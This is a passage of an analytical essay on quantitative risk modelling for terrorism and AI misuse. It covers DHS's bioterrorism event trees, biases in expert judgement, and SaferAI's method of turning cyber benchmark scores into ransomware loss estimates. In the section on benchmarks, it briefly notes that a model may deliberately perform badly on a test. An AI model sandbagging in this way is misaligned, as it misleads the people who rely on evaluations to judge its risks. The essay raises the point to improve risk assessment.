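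DHS took its method from nuclear power, and the reviewers traced it to the *Reactor Safety Study*. The National Research Council's *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security’s Biological Threat Risk* describes an event tree with 17 stages, which followed an attack from the terrorists' first decision to the authorities' detection of it and could have up to a billion paths. Experts supplied probabilities for every branch, including those where a terrorist or an official made a choice. For each of 28 biological agents, a computer sampled 500 versions of the tree, and DHS ranked the agents by expected deaths. DHS reported each agent's risk only as a share of the total, so the reviewers couldn't tell how many deaths the model predicted.

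In its final report in 2008, the National Research Council committee advised DHS not to base decisions on the assessment until DHS had corrected its faults. Some of the committee's complaints were about excessive detail, such as modelling the spread of disease more finely than the available data allowed. But its main objection was that the probability of an adversary's decision "should be an output of analysis, not an input". It also thought that every assumption in the model would change after a first attack, so the same tree could not describe a second attack.

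The committee wrote that probability theory suits the task and that no alternative is needed, and it wanted experts to keep estimating the chances of events that nobody deliberately causes. The review therefore supports the first group of sceptics on one kind of input, but not anyone who wants to stop using probabilities altogether.

Five of the committee's members restated the criticism in plainer terms in *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008). They imagined using the same method before the attacks of 11 September 2001. Experts would have given small probabilities to attackers choosing the World Trade Center as a target and aircraft as a weapon. Multiplying these probabilities together, and then by the number of deaths, would have made the risk look insignificant.

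This analogy is less convincing than it sounds, because any single scenario out of thousands should have a small probability, and an analyst who adds up all the scenarios still gets the full risk. The error comes from spreading the probability too evenly across the scenarios. Suppose terrorists have 1,000 possible attacks, of which 999 would kill ten people each and one would kill 3,000. An attack kills 13 people on average if each is equally likely, but 3,000 if the terrorists look for the worst one and find it.

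### Making the attacker's choice an output

The National Research Council's *Improving the Department of Homeland Security’s Biological Threat Risk Assessment* offers three replacements. The simplest is to turn the event tree into a decision tree. Wherever the terrorists have a choice, the analyst drops the experts' probabilities and assumes the terrorists take the branch with the highest expected damage. The right-hand column of the table shows the result for the two buildings.

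The second is a model with three moves. The government chooses a set of defences $d$ that the attacker can see, the attacker chooses an attack $a$, and the government then limits the damage with a response $m$, using whatever it has already bought. The best defence is the one that solves

$$\min_d \; \max_a \; \min_m \; (\text{damage}_{d,a} - \text{mitigated}_{d,a,m})$$

where the first term is the expected damage from the attack and the second is the amount that the response prevents. The third replacement comes from game theory and treats the damage from each pair of choices as uncertain. The committee admitted that this one could not yet choose among whole packages of defences, and that nobody knew how long it would take to run on a realistic problem.

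The committee described the three-move model as very conservative, because in it the government prepares for the worst attack available. The model assumes that the attacker wants to maximise exactly what the government wants to minimise. If the attacker wants something else, the committee argued, the government will do better than the model predicts. The model is therefore useful for setting an upper limit on the loss, but less reliable for judging how much a particular defence would reduce it. For example, if the group prefers the second building for its symbolism, protecting the first building leaves the expected loss at 40.

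### The department's reply

DHS (2008) responded in a long review of a draft of the report that its intelligence analysts had already considered terrorists' aims, and the damage they might do, when estimating probabilities. One committee member had agreed at a meeting that analysts could do this. DHS found only one real mathematical error in its work and said that it did not change the ranking. A simpler method that DHS had run in parallel also confirmed 75% to 80% of the priorities, though both methods could still be wrong about terrorists.

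The more damaging reply was that the committee's replacements assumed an attacker would know which attack does the most harm. DHS pointed out that the American government, after years of sophisticated modelling, could not always predict the consequences of a biological attack, and that terrorists were unlikely to do better. A modeller would need to know how much damage the terrorists *expected* to do, and no such data existed. In the two-building example, a group that did not know about the new guards might still attack the first building, for an expected loss of only 10.

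DHS also attached a note by two risk analysts, Barry Ezell and Detlof von Winterfeldt, who suggested a simpler fix. In the version that DHS (2008) released, they argue that every attack probability is conditional on the defences in place, so the analyst should ask the experts again whenever those defences change. This works well in the example. If the specialists revise their 70% and 30% to 10% and 90% once the guards arrive, the original formula gives an expected loss of 37, close to the 40 for an attacker who always switches. The drawback is the number of questions, since a government that can combine ten defences in any way has 1,024 possible packages to ask about.

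Ezell and von Winterfeldt also polled seven leading specialists in risk and decision analysis. Five agreed that event trees and similar methods are useful for assessing terrorism risk. The other two had reservations about relying on these methods alone, but wanted to add other methods and keep the probabilities. DHS commissioned the poll. The specialists didn't necessarily know the 2006 model, so their answers are evidence about the general method, not about how well DHS used it.

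The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation also criticised DHS's assessment process for emphasising disastrous outcomes and American vulnerabilities while giving little attention to what was known about adversaries' intentions and abilities. Assuming that attackers always choose the most damaging option would make that problem worse.

DHS had a reasonable case for ranking threats under existing defences, since experts can consider an enemy's aims without a model of how the enemy decides. But the assessment was also meant to guide spending on new defences, and the committee's objection is hard to answer there. DHS later promised to adopt all "credible, substantiated and actionable" recommendations, but DHS itself would decide which ones qualified.

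### Events that nobody can count

The second objection is familiar from arguments about whether AI could destroy humanity. In 2024 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that estimates of the chance of human extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide policy.

Forecasters can usually back up a probability by counting similar past cases or by calculating from parts whose behaviour is well known, as Rasmussen's team tried to do with valves and pumps. Failing that, they can point to a good record on similar questions. None of these is available for human extinction. It has never happened, there is no tested theory of how AI would cause it, and no forecaster has a record of predicting extinctions correctly.

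Counting also requires a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to the new one. Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance of an event next year at 1 in $n + 2$ after $n$ years without one. For a terrorist attack that kills a million people, an analyst who counts the 80 years from 1946 to 2025 gets 1 in 82, or about 12,000 expected deaths a year. An analyst who thinks ChatGPT made earlier years a poor guide might count only the three full years since its release and get 1 in 5, or 200,000 expected deaths a year. Both analysts use the same record, which contains no such attacks. Most people would reject 1 in 5 as absurd, but they would be relying on what else they know about terrorists, not on the count.

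How much of this applies to AI misuse depends on the attack. For ransomware, all three kinds of support exist, at least in part. Researchers can count past attacks, test whether an AI model helps with particular steps, and soon compare forecasts of next year's losses with the actual losses. The sceptics' argument applies almost unchanged to estimates of the overall frequency of biological attacks with mass casualties.

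Even with ransomware, the analyst has to choose a reference class. In the earlier Bayesian network, which used invented figures, attacks on small firms succeeded about 13% of the time overall, 26% of the time at weakly defended firms, and 0.3% of the time at well-defended ones. All three figures are correct, but the kitchen-fittings firm can't know which applies to it until somebody examines its defences.

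The records are also less reliable than they look. Murray and colleagues note that attackers reveal little about their operations, and usually only their successes, while victims often keep quiet to protect their reputations. Data more than a year old may no longer be accurate. For example, the Cl0p gang was once known for both encrypting and stealing its victims' files but now increasingly just steals them, so older figures for the encryption step are a poor guide to its current behavior.

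Some attacks have no record. Murray and colleagues give the example of amateurs who attack the control systems of a uranium processing plant. If nobody does this today, the number of attackers and the number of attempts are both zero, and multiplying zero by any factor for AI still gives zero, so the analyst has to propose absolute numbers without a baseline. Murray and colleagues accept that their method won't work for entirely new kinds of attack and that analysts will need a different one.

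The usual reply to sceptics is that a government that refuses to estimate the chance of a disaster must still decide whether to pay for protection against it, and that decision implies something about the chance. A rough estimate is often enough. Suppose a measure costs $10 million a year and would prevent a $10 billion disaster. It is worth buying if the chance of the disaster is more than 1 in 1,000 a year. If every serious estimate lies between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10, the measure is worth buying whichever estimate is right. But if the estimates run from 1 in a million to 1 in 10, they can't settle the decision, and the sceptics have a point.

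### When gangs and firms both react

The first objection also applies to current AI risk models, because they hold defences constant. Suppose again that an AI model raises the gangs' chance of gaining administrator privileges from 0.4 to 0.6. Each gang then completes 2.4 attacks a year instead of 1.6, and the annual ransomware loss rises from $40 million to $60 million. Ransomware has become more profitable, so more criminals will probably take it up. Firms that lose more money also have more reason to spend on defence. The table shows one possible sequence, with invented figures.

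| What happens | Gangs | Chance that an attack succeeds | Annual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the AI model | 100 | 0.08 | $40 million |
| Gangs start to use it | 100 | 0.12 | $60 million |
| Higher profits attract 50 more gangs | 150 | 0.12 | $90 million |
| Firms improve their defences | 150 | 0.06 | $45 million |

In the last row, each gang completes only 1.2 attacks a year, fewer than before the AI model existed, so some gangs will give up. The $45 million also leaves out the cost of the new defences. If 20,000 firms each spent $2,000 on them, that would add $40 million, and the AI model would have cost the firms far more than the change in ransomware losses suggests.

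Murray and colleagues' model can represent part of this sequence. They recognise that a higher success rate may attract more attackers, and their specialists estimate the number of attackers separately for different levels of AI ability. They left out the defenders' response because they expect attackers to adopt AI faster. That assumption is fair for the first months after a release, but much harder to defend in their forecasts for AI models that can solve every task in the tests they use, because firms might have had years to respond by then.

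Murray and colleagues say they could readily extend the model to include defence. The structure would be easy to add, but specialists would have to estimate how many gangs each extra dollar of profit attracts and how quickly firms react to losses. Bad estimates might make the forecast worse than leaving these reactions out. An analyst could instead ask specialists for the total loss and let them allow for such reactions. But one specialist might assume that firms respond within a month and another that they never respond, and neither would know why their totals differed.

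AI developers face a version of the two-building problem. If a company restricts its own model, gangs may switch to a slightly weaker one that anybody can download. An analyst who assumes that they won't switch will greatly overestimate how much harm the restriction prevents.

### Whether a written scenario avoids the problem

A story contains no probabilities, but it avoids only the second objection, because describing an attack doesn't require knowing how often such attacks happen. An official who spends money because of the story still has to judge how likely the attack is.

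The first objection applies even more strongly to stories. A scenario in which terrorists attack the first building has the same effect as giving that choice a probability of 100%. The expected loss is then 50, and a reader who imagines the same attack after the guards arrive will think the loss has fallen to 10. If the group switches buildings, the expected loss is actually 40. The analyst with fixed probabilities predicted 19, which is also too low but closer, because that analyst gave the second building some weight.

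Exercises have the same weakness if the planners write the attack beforehand. The National Research Council committee called TOPOFF 3 the most comprehensive terrorism response exercise the United States had ever held, but noted that officials were responding to attacks "scripted in advance". It recommended red teams, whose members play terrorists with their own goals, resources and information, and try to win. A red team that sees guards at the first building can go to the second. The committee considered red teaming a relatively cheap way for decision makers to learn what they have overlooked about their opponents, but said that it doesn't directly show how to divide money among defences.

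A scenario writer can do something similar by giving the story to a colleague after each proposed defence and asking what the attackers would do next.

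## Does splitting an attack into steps improve judgement?

An analyst who wants to know how much ransomware will cost small firms next year can ask a specialist for the total. Alternatively, the analyst can ask how many gangs there are, how often they attack and how often each step of an attack succeeds, then multiply the answers. Murray and colleagues use the second method, and their specialists told them that narrower questions are easier to reason about. Critics reply that this moves the errors from the answers to the structure that combines them. Psychologists have run experiments on related questions since the 1970s, and many of these show that people's estimates of an event's probability change easily with how the event is described.

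### Why a detailed story is easy to believe

Two events can't be more likely to happen together than either one is to happen at all. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) call this the conjunction rule and violations of it the conjunction fallacy.

One of their experiments took place at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. Most of the 115 participants were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability that both this suspension and a Soviet invasion of Poland would happen that year. The second group's estimates were more than three times as high, although the combination was less likely than the suspension alone. Another question to the forecasters and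 a question to 245 Canadian students produced smaller effects in the same direction.

| Who answered | Event alone | Average estimate | Event with a cause added | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasters | US and Soviet Union suspend relations | 0.14% | Soviet Union invades Poland, and relations are suspended | 0.47% |
| Forecasters | US oil consumption falls by 30% | 0.22% | Oil prices rise dramatically, and consumption falls by 30% | 0.36% |
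| Students | A flood in North America drowns more than 1,000 people | 2.2% | A Californian earthquake causes a flood that drowns more than 1,000 | 3.1% |

(The averages are geometric means, which a few very high answers distort less than ordinary ones.)

A motive can have the same effect as a cause. In another experiment, students read about a convicted smuggler under police investigation and ranked what the police might conclude. When one option was that he had killed an employee, 23% of students ranked it as more likely than his being a drug addict. When that option also gave a motive, to stop the employee talking to the police, the share was 50%. A motive is one of the first things people supply when they write an attack scenario.

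The forecasters have a reasonable defence. None of them saw both versions of a question, so none of them contradicted themselves. Those who read about Poland may have learned of a route to a diplomatic break that hadn't occurred to the others. If so, the longer description corrected an estimate that would otherwise have been too low.

That defence doesn't work for a betting experiment in the same paper. Students bet on which of several colour sequences would turn up in 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. One option was red, green, red, red, red, and another was the same sequence with an extra green in front, so the shorter one would appear whenever the longer one did. Students could compare the two directly, and 125 of them played for a $25 prize. Of those 125, 65% chose the longer sequence, apparently because the extra green made it look more typical of the die.

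A story can therefore raise a reader's estimate because it reveals a new route or because its details fit together well. Only the first is a good reason, and readers will find it hard to tell which one moved them. Tversky and Kahneman accept that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible, but they warn that relying on them to assess probabilities "can be highly misleading". They also point out that stories are biased towards plans succeeding, because success follows one series of likely steps, whereas failure can come about in many ways, each unlikely. The kitchen-fittings story leaves these failures out, and a reader who thinks of them can easily dismiss them one at a time.

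### What people overlook in a tree

A fault tree should help with this, because the analyst has to write down the other possibilities. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) showed students and car mechanics trees of the reasons a car might fail to start, and left some main branches out of some of the trees.

Heuer (1999) describes the experiment with the mechanics in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, a book based on his articles for CIA analysts. The full tree had seven branches, including the battery, the ignition, vandalism and "all other problems". One group saw all seven and divided 100 imaginary cars that wouldn't start among them. Another group saw a tree without three of the branches. Those mechanics should have moved all the cars from the missing branches into "all other problems", but that category grew by only half as much as it should have. If the missing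 branches accounted for 40 cars in 100, the mechanics assigned about 20 of them to the wrong causes. People who weren't mechanics did much worse.

These mechanics knew far more about cars than anyone knows about attacks that use next year's AI models. A cyber specialist who sees a tree without a branch for stolen passwords will probably give "other ways in" too low a probability. This likely error also weakens Kaplan and Garrick's remedy for forgotten scenarios, which is to add an "other" category.

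Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations: people may not think of the missing causes (availability), may be unsure what each branch covers (ambiguity), or may trust that whoever drew the tree included everything important (credibility). An analyst can deal with the first by asking specialists to list causes before they see the tree, and with the second by defining the branches better. Misplaced trust is harder to fix, especially if the specialists know that other experts spent months drawing the tree.

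### Listing the parts of an event

Even when a tree leaves nothing out, the way it divides the possibilities can change people's estimates. People give a lower probability that somebody died of "natural causes" than of "heart disease, cancer, or other natural causes", although the two mean the same thing. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, call listing the components in this way unpacking. Unpacking an event raises its judged probability, and unpacking the alternatives lowers it. Fischhoff and colleagues had found something similar with the car, where people judged a cause to be more important when the tree showed it as two branches.

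Whoever draws the tree can therefore raise or lower the estimate without supplying any probabilities. A security firm with a product to sell could raise it by listing ten ways into a network, and an AI company could lower it by listing ten ways a defence might stop the gang. The effect can be large if specialists are reluctant to give very small probabilities. Suppose that they never go below 1%, even for a hopeless route, and that the routes are independent. Ten hopeless routes would then give an estimated chance of nearly 10% that at least one works, and 100 would give 63%.

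The size and direction of such errors vary. If people were consistent, their estimates for an event and for its opposite would add up to 100%. Idson, Krantz and colleagues found totals both above and below 100% in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, which *Support Theory* does not allow for. An analyst therefore can't correct for the way a tree is drawn by taking a fixed percentage off every estimate.

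Changing the form of the question may help. Collins's *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky* reviews the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer's argument that many such errors, including the conjunction fallacy, can be "made to disappear" if researchers ask about frequencies instead of probabilities. Tversky and Koehler also found a weaker unpacking effect with frequencies. A threat modeller could ask how many of 1,000 attempts would give a gang administrator privileges. This is an easy improvement, but it doesn't solve the problem of missing branches, since the mechanics were already answering in cars per hundred.

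### Why long chains can give estimates that are too low

The ransomware calculation multiplies the probabilities of four steps that must all succeed, so slightly underestimating each step can make the overall estimate too low. If every step really succeeds nine times in ten but a specialist cautiously says eight, the estimate for the whole attack is about 41%, when the true figure is about 66%.

| Number of steps | Correct chance that all succeed | Specialist's estimate | Estimate too low by a factor of |
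|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 0.66 | 0.41 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.11 | 3.2 |
| 20 | 0.12 | 0.01 | 10.5 |

Small errors in the probability of each step compound when the steps are multiplied together. If each of twenty steps has a true probability of 0.9 and a forecaster estimates 0.8 for each, the overall estimate is about ten times too low. Critics call this the multiple-stage fallacy. A well-known example is a 2015 article in which the forecaster Nate Silver set out six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. Assuming an even chance at each stage, Silver put Trump's overall chance at about 2%, but Trump won the nomination.

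People may underestimate the chance of success at later steps because they don't adjust enough for the earlier ones having succeeded. This is the shared-cause problem again, and it gets worse as the chain gets longer. Suppose half the gangs are skilled and complete each step with probability 0.8, while the other half complete each with probability 0.2. A gang that has completed three steps is almost certainly skilled, so its chance at the fourth is 0.79, compared with 0.5 for a random gang at the first. The correct chance of completing all four is about 21%, but a specialist who estimates 0.5 for every step gets 6%.

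Conditional questions like those of Murray and colleagues should prevent this, but to answer them well, a specialist who thinks gangs are incompetent has to imagine having been wrong about them several times in a row. A chain also covers only one way for an attack to succeed. The GTG-2002 extortion campaign would have counted as a failure in a chain that ended in encryption, because the attacker stole files without encrypting them.

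In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman defends step-by-step estimates. One of his own posts, about the chance that frozen bodies can be revived, is among the standard examples of the fallacy. He replies that two failures are too few to show that the method usually misleads, and that thinking through the steps guards against the habit of expecting plans to go smoothly. He also points out that businesses routinely predict how many people will buy something by estimating how many will get through each stage before the purchase, with fairly good results.

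Businesses can usually count how many people got through each stage last month, so the business example supports splitting an attack into steps when there are records for the steps, as there are for some parts of ransomware attacks. It is much weaker support for doing so when specialists have to guess about the steps.

### When four guesses are better than one

Whether splitting helps depends on how much better people are at the narrow questions. Suppose a specialist's direct guess at annual losses is typically wrong by a factor of ten, and the analyst asks for four quantities instead and multiplies them.

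- If each answer is typically wrong by a factor of two, in a random direction, some of the errors cancel and the product is typically wrong by a factor of about four. Splitting has helped.
- If each is wrong by a factor of four, the product is wrong by a factor of about 16, and the analyst should have asked for the total.
- If each is wrong by only a factor of two but all four are too low, the product is also 16 times too low.

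Splitting therefore works best when there is separate evidence for each quantity and no common reason for the answers to err in the same direction. Governments count the small firms in a country, but there is no such separate evidence for the chance that a gang with an unreleased AI model can spread through a network. If one specialist gives all four answers, that person's general optimism or pessimism about AI may also affect all of them.

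All this assumes the formula is correct. If it leaves out a route or a reaction, the estimate can be badly wrong even when every answer is right.

### The argument over asking for the total

SaferAI's researchers have publicly debated this with a critic who thinks they would get more accurate estimates by showing specialists everything known about a new AI model and asking them for the total annual damage. Experts who have seen what the model can do know more than can be learned from its benchmark scores, and can allow for things the formula omits. These include the reactions of gangs and firms, governments stepping in if losses became enormous, and defenders using the same model to find flaws in their own software. The critic still wants specialists to explain their totals, with rough calculations if they like, so that others can check the reasoning.

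SaferAI's researchers answered that specialists asked for a total would picture different scenarios. Even on narrow questions, their experts often disagreed about what the question meant. When everyone has the same step in mind, any remaining disagreement is about the facts. The researchers also cited three studies from 1988 to 1996, including one by Kleinmuntz and colleagues, which the textbook *Uncertain Judgments* treats as evidence that narrower questions produce better estimates. They added that the studies are old and may not apply to models like theirs.

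They also want to know which factors drive the risk, and a total doesn't show this. The critic could ask specialists about it, but the researchers prefer an explicit network because it shows exactly where people disagree.

Their weakest argument is that experts agree more easily on narrow questions. Suppose two specialists agree on every input to the ransomware formula, which then gives $60 million. Asked for the total, one says $45 million because firms will improve their defences, and the other says $200 million because new gangs will quickly join in. The published estimate would look like a consensus, although neither believes it. The critic raised this objection and concluded that if people disagree about the total, the analyst should ask them at least one question that they answer differently.

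The researchers replied that different totals may only mean that people interpreted the question differently. This is true, but an analyst could check whether this happened by asking the two specialists to explain their totals.

Both sides made concessions. SaferAI's researchers said it was unclear whether the gains from narrow questions survive when a simple formula combines the answers. They said their models' biggest drawback for now was probably that they are static. They also granted that experts' different interpretations might be useful, because averaging the experts' totals would average over many assumptions about the world. They said they had no good counterargument to this and hadn't tested it. The critic wanted better data on narrow questions too, as long as specialists used it to inform a judgement about the total, and admitted to not knowing the field well.

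The researchers would like to run both methods and use the totals to find where their breakdown is unrealistic, but they lacked the time and the money to pay cybersecurity specialists. The plan is sensible, though a gap between the two estimates wouldn't show which one was wrong.

### An experiment that could settle it

To find out which method is more accurate, researchers would have to compare both with what actually happens. They could give several dozen specialists the same information about AI models and the same definition of a ransomware attack on a small firm, and assign them at random to four groups:

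1. The first group estimates next year's number of attacks and total losses directly.
2. The second answers questions about each step, and the analyst multiplies the answers.
3. The third answers the same questions, sees the product, and then gives its own total.
4. The fourth reads a detailed story of one attack and then estimates the totals.

A year later, the researchers would score every estimate against the recorded figures. They would need separate forecasts for many countries and industries, because one very large attack can dominate a national total. The direct question would also have to cover the same kinds of attack as the steps, or the two methods would be predicting different things.

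If the second group did best, SaferAI's approach would have good support. If the third group beat the second, that would be evidence that specialists know things the formula leaves out, and analysts should let them override it. The fourth group would show whether a story makes estimates worse, as the conjunction experiments suggest, or better, by reminding people of something they had forgotten. The researchers could also give half of the second group a tree with one branch missing, to see whether cyber specialists are better at noticing the gap than the mechanics were.

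The experiment would work only for harms that happen often enough for researchers to count them. For biological attacks, researchers could test the methods on substitutes, such as forecasts of how much an AI model will help volunteers in a controlled trial. The method that does best on substitutes might still forecast attacks badly, because a trial can't show how many people would attempt an attack.

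## Can AI's contribution be written as a change to a baseline?

A company that is deciding whether to release an AI model needs to know how much harm the model would add to the harm that attackers already do. Analysts usually estimate the risk without AI first, then ask how each part of the calculation would change if attackers had the model. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, describes two current methods. One uses a Bayesian network to set risk thresholds, as Jackson and colleagues propose. The other is SaferAI's method, which has six steps:

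1. Choose which attacks to model.
2. Break each attack down into risk factors.
3. Estimate the baseline value of every factor, without useful help from AI.
4. Choose key risk indicators, which are measurable signs of what an AI model can do. In practice these are scores on benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks).
5. Ask specialists what each factor would be if attackers had an AI model with a given score.
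6. Combine the answers by Monte Carlo simulation into a range for the total.

For attacks by people, Murray and colleagues use four factors:

$$\text{annual loss} = \text{actors} \times \text{attempts per actor} \times P(\text{success}) \times \text{loss per success}$$

### The ransomware example with AI

Suppose that a new AI model changes all four factors in the $40 million ransomware calculation. It raises the chance of gaining administrator privileges from 0.4 to 0.6, which raises the chance that a whole attack succeeds from 0.08 to 0.12. It saves each group enough time to attack 30 firms a year instead of 20. The higher profits attract 20 new groups. The average loss rises by a tenth because the model can read a victim's accounts and work out what the firm can afford.

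| Risk factor | Without AI | With AI | Multiplied by | Share of the rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 100 | 120 | 1.2 | 17% |
| Attempts per group per year | 20 | 30 | 1.5 | 37% |
| Probability of success | 0.08 | 0.12 | 1.5 | 37% |
| Loss per success | $250,000 | $275,000 | 1.1 | 9% |
| Annual loss | $40 million | $118.8 million | 2.97 | 100% |

No factor rises by more than half, but the annual loss almost triples.

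The last column needs some explanation, because there is no obvious way to divide a rise of $78.8 million among factors that multiply one another. If the analyst changes the number of groups first, it adds $8 million. If the analyst changes it last, when the other three factors are already higher, it adds $19.8 million. Logarithms avoid this problem because they turn multiplication into addition:

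$$\ln 2.97 = \ln 1.2 + \ln 1.5 + \ln 1.5 + \ln 1.1$$

$$1.0886 = 0.1823 + 0.4055 + 0.4055 + 0.0953$$

The number of groups accounts for 0.1823 of the 1.0886, or about 17%.

Murray and colleagues divide the rise using Shapley values, from game theory. A player's Shapley value is the average amount that player adds to the team's winnings across every order in which the players could join. Four factors can change in 24 orders. On a logarithmic scale, going from 100 groups to 120 adds 0.1823 in every order, so the Shapley value is the logarithm of the multiplier, 1.2. This works only because the model is purely multiplicative. Averaging the dollar amounts over the 24 orders gives the same shares here to the nearest percent, but the two methods can differ more when the multipliers are larger.

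These shares can mislead anyone choosing a remedy. If a safeguard returned the probability of success to 0.08 and changed nothing else, the annual loss would fall by $39.6 million, which is half of the rise, although the share assigned to that probability is only 37%. The savings from reversing each of the four changes separately add up to $109.8 million, more than the whole rise.

### From a test score to a probability

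Murray and colleagues looked at two dozen cybersecurity benchmarks and used two, BountyBench and Cybench. They rejected most of the others, often because the questions were multiple-choice or an AI model marked the answers. BountyBench is the test built from real software flaws. Cybench consists of 40 hacking puzzles, each with a record of how long the fastest human team took to solve it.

To connect a score to a risk factor, the analysts choose about five tasks of increasing difficulty. They ask each specialist to suppose that a particular task is the hardest one the attackers' AI model can solve. This means that the model succeeds at it, and at easier tasks, more than nine times in ten, and usually fails at harder ones. The specialist thinks about what else such a model could probably do and then estimates the factor. For the step of gaining administrator privileges, the (invented) answers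 might be:

| Hardest task the AI model can solve, by the fastest human team's time | Chance that the gang gains administrator privileges |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.40 |
| 10 minutes | 0.41 |
| 1 hour | 0.48 |
| 2 hours | 0.56 |
| 4 hours | 0.64 |
| 8 hours | 0.70 |

The analysts then interpolate, so a model that can solve tasks of up to three hours gets a probability of 0.60, as in the example above. When a new model comes out, anyone can run the benchmark and look up the probability without consulting the specialists again. But making the table takes a lot of work. In the small-firm ransomware study, each specialist had to give 50 estimates, even though the team left out any factor with a baseline probability of 85% or more.

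SaferAI first tried this on a single step of one attack. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos et al., 2025) describes a criminal group that sends deceptive emails to a large American company, installs malicious software and steals data or money. Professional forecasters had estimated a 25% chance that such a group could develop and deploy the software without AI. At a two-hour online workshop, cybersecurity specialists estimated how much AI would raise that chance, using five Cybench tasks that had taken the fastest human teams between 7 minutes and five and a half hours.

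They estimated that models of the time, such as OpenAI's o1, raised the chance to between 30% and 35%, and that a model able to solve the hardest tasks would raise it to between 40% and 65%. Seven specialists answered all the questions, but Murray and colleagues excluded the answers of two who had misunderstood what they were estimating.

The specialists had worked in two groups, which disagreed. One thought that many criminals have limited technical skills and would gain a lot from a model that could solve hard puzzles. The other thought that puzzles are neat and self-contained, whereas real malicious software is "messy", so solving them is weak evidence of being able to make it. On the fourth task, the three remaining members of the first group gave final estimates of 55% or 60%, and the two remaining members of the second group both gave 33%. The groups' averages were about 18 percentage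 points apart before members talked to their colleagues and 25 points apart afterwards. Discussion had brought people closer to their own group and further from the other one, so hardly anyone's estimate was close to the combined average.

In a multiplicative model, going from 25% to 33% raises the annual loss by about a third, while going from 25% to 58% more than doubles it. More testing of the same kind wouldn't settle which estimate is right, because both groups had seen the same tasks and interpreted them differently.

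### When the benchmark measures something else

Neither Cybench nor BountyBench tests how well an AI model can deceive people. Murray and colleagues still link steps that involve deception to one of the two, assuming that a model's general ability gives some indication of how well it can deceive. That is reasonable if abilities rise together, but a model might write excellent fraudulent emails and be poor at hacking puzzles. The puzzles are also hard to rank by difficulty. Some take people a long time only because they are tedious, and tedium may not slow a computer down.

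A test can also understate what a model can do, either because the testers didn't try hard enough or because the model deliberately did badly. Every factor the analysts estimate from that score would then be too low at once. Murray and colleagues call this a potentially massive common cause of underestimation. A calculation that treats the score as exact will not show this error.

After the first trial, they recommended measuring the steps more directly with uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without AI. Such a study would be much better evidence than a puzzle score, but it can't test models that don't exist yet or show how the best state hackers would perform, and its results go out of date quickly. Benchmarks are cheap enough to run on every new model, so analysts will probably need both, with occasional uplift studies to check the table.

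### Nothing to multiply

No multiplier can raise a baseline of zero, and this problem arises with ordinary crime as well as with amateurs who attack a uranium plant. Suppose that no gang attacks firms with fewer than five employees, because the ransom wouldn't cover the cost of the work. An AI model that automates most of the work could make these firms worth attacking. The analyst then has to estimate the new attacks from scratch, say 50 groups that each attack 200 such firms a year, succeed 2% of the time and cause $10,000 of damage per success. These attacks add $2 million to the annual loss, but the analyst has to include them as a separate term, so the logarithmic shares no longer apply to the total.

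A baseline close to zero is nearly as awkward. Suppose AI would raise the rate of a certain kind of attack to once a decade. The multiplier is 10 if the attack used to happen once a century and 100 if it happened once in a thousand years, and no one could use records to determine which baseline is right. The increase in attacks per year is almost the same in both cases, so for rare attacks it is safer to report the increase than the multiplier.

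Probabilities also can't exceed 100%. Encryption already succeeds 80% of the time, so AI can't make it succeed one and a half times as often. Murray and colleagues avoid impossible answers by asking specialists for the new probability itself. They also accept that a baseline doesn't fit scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system, since that risk wouldn't exist without AI.

When an attacker takes a new route, the factors in the calculation may no longer describe the attack. In the AI version of the ransomware example, a gang spreads through the network in 15% of attempts and encrypts the files in 12%. The 3% in which it spreads but doesn't encrypt the files count as failures. If AI lets the gang extort money in half of those cases by threatening to publish stolen files, the probability of success rises to 13.5%, and the annual loss is about $134 million instead of $118.8 million.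 The chance of encrypting the files hasn't changed, so a specialist asked about that step will correctly report no uplift.

Engineers often allow for this with a "leak" term, a small probability that the outcome occurs by a route not included in the model. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that the term is important but set it to zero for simplicity. They argue that wholly new kinds of attack will probably be a small part of the risk over the next 12 months. That assumption is fair for one year but weaker for their estimates of what would happen once AI could solve every task in the benchmarks, since attackers with such an AI would have more ways to change their methods.

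### A baseline that already contains AI

In the baseline world of Murray and colleagues' cyber study, any AI that attackers have is too weak to solve even the easiest benchmark task considered. Most of the data behind the baseline cover the two or three years before the study appeared in December 2025. To support this baseline, they note that GPT-4o, a leading OpenAI model in May 2024, solved only 12.5% of Cybench. But GPT-4o did solve some tasks, and models of that period were already good at writing emails. AI probably affected the baseline data less for steps that resemble hacking puzzles than for steps that involve deception.

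A specialist reviewed each baseline model. To test these reviews, the team falsified three of the twelve probabilities in one model, and the reasons given for them, and the reviewer objected to all three. The result is encouraging, but it comes from only one reviewer. He might not have noticed a baseline figure that was slightly too high because some of the criminals it was based on had used AI.

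Newer data will be harder to use as a baseline because it already includes some of AI's effects. Jackson and colleagues describe people with no knowledge of cryptography who were selling ransomware to other criminals in 2025, with AI making up for the missing skill. Suppose that last year's records show ransomware losses of $60 million, of which $20 million is due to AI models already in use, and that a new model brings the loss to $118.8 million. That is about double the recorded loss and almost triple the $40 million that would have been lost without AI. Both comparisons are correct, but the first measures the effect of the new model and the second measures the effect of AI as a whole.

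Keeping a baseline from 2023 also introduces error, because gangs change their methods and firms change their defences for many reasons besides AI. Each year the baseline becomes a worse guide to what ransomware would look like without AI, and nobody will be able to observe that world to correct the figure.

### Comparing a model with the ones before it

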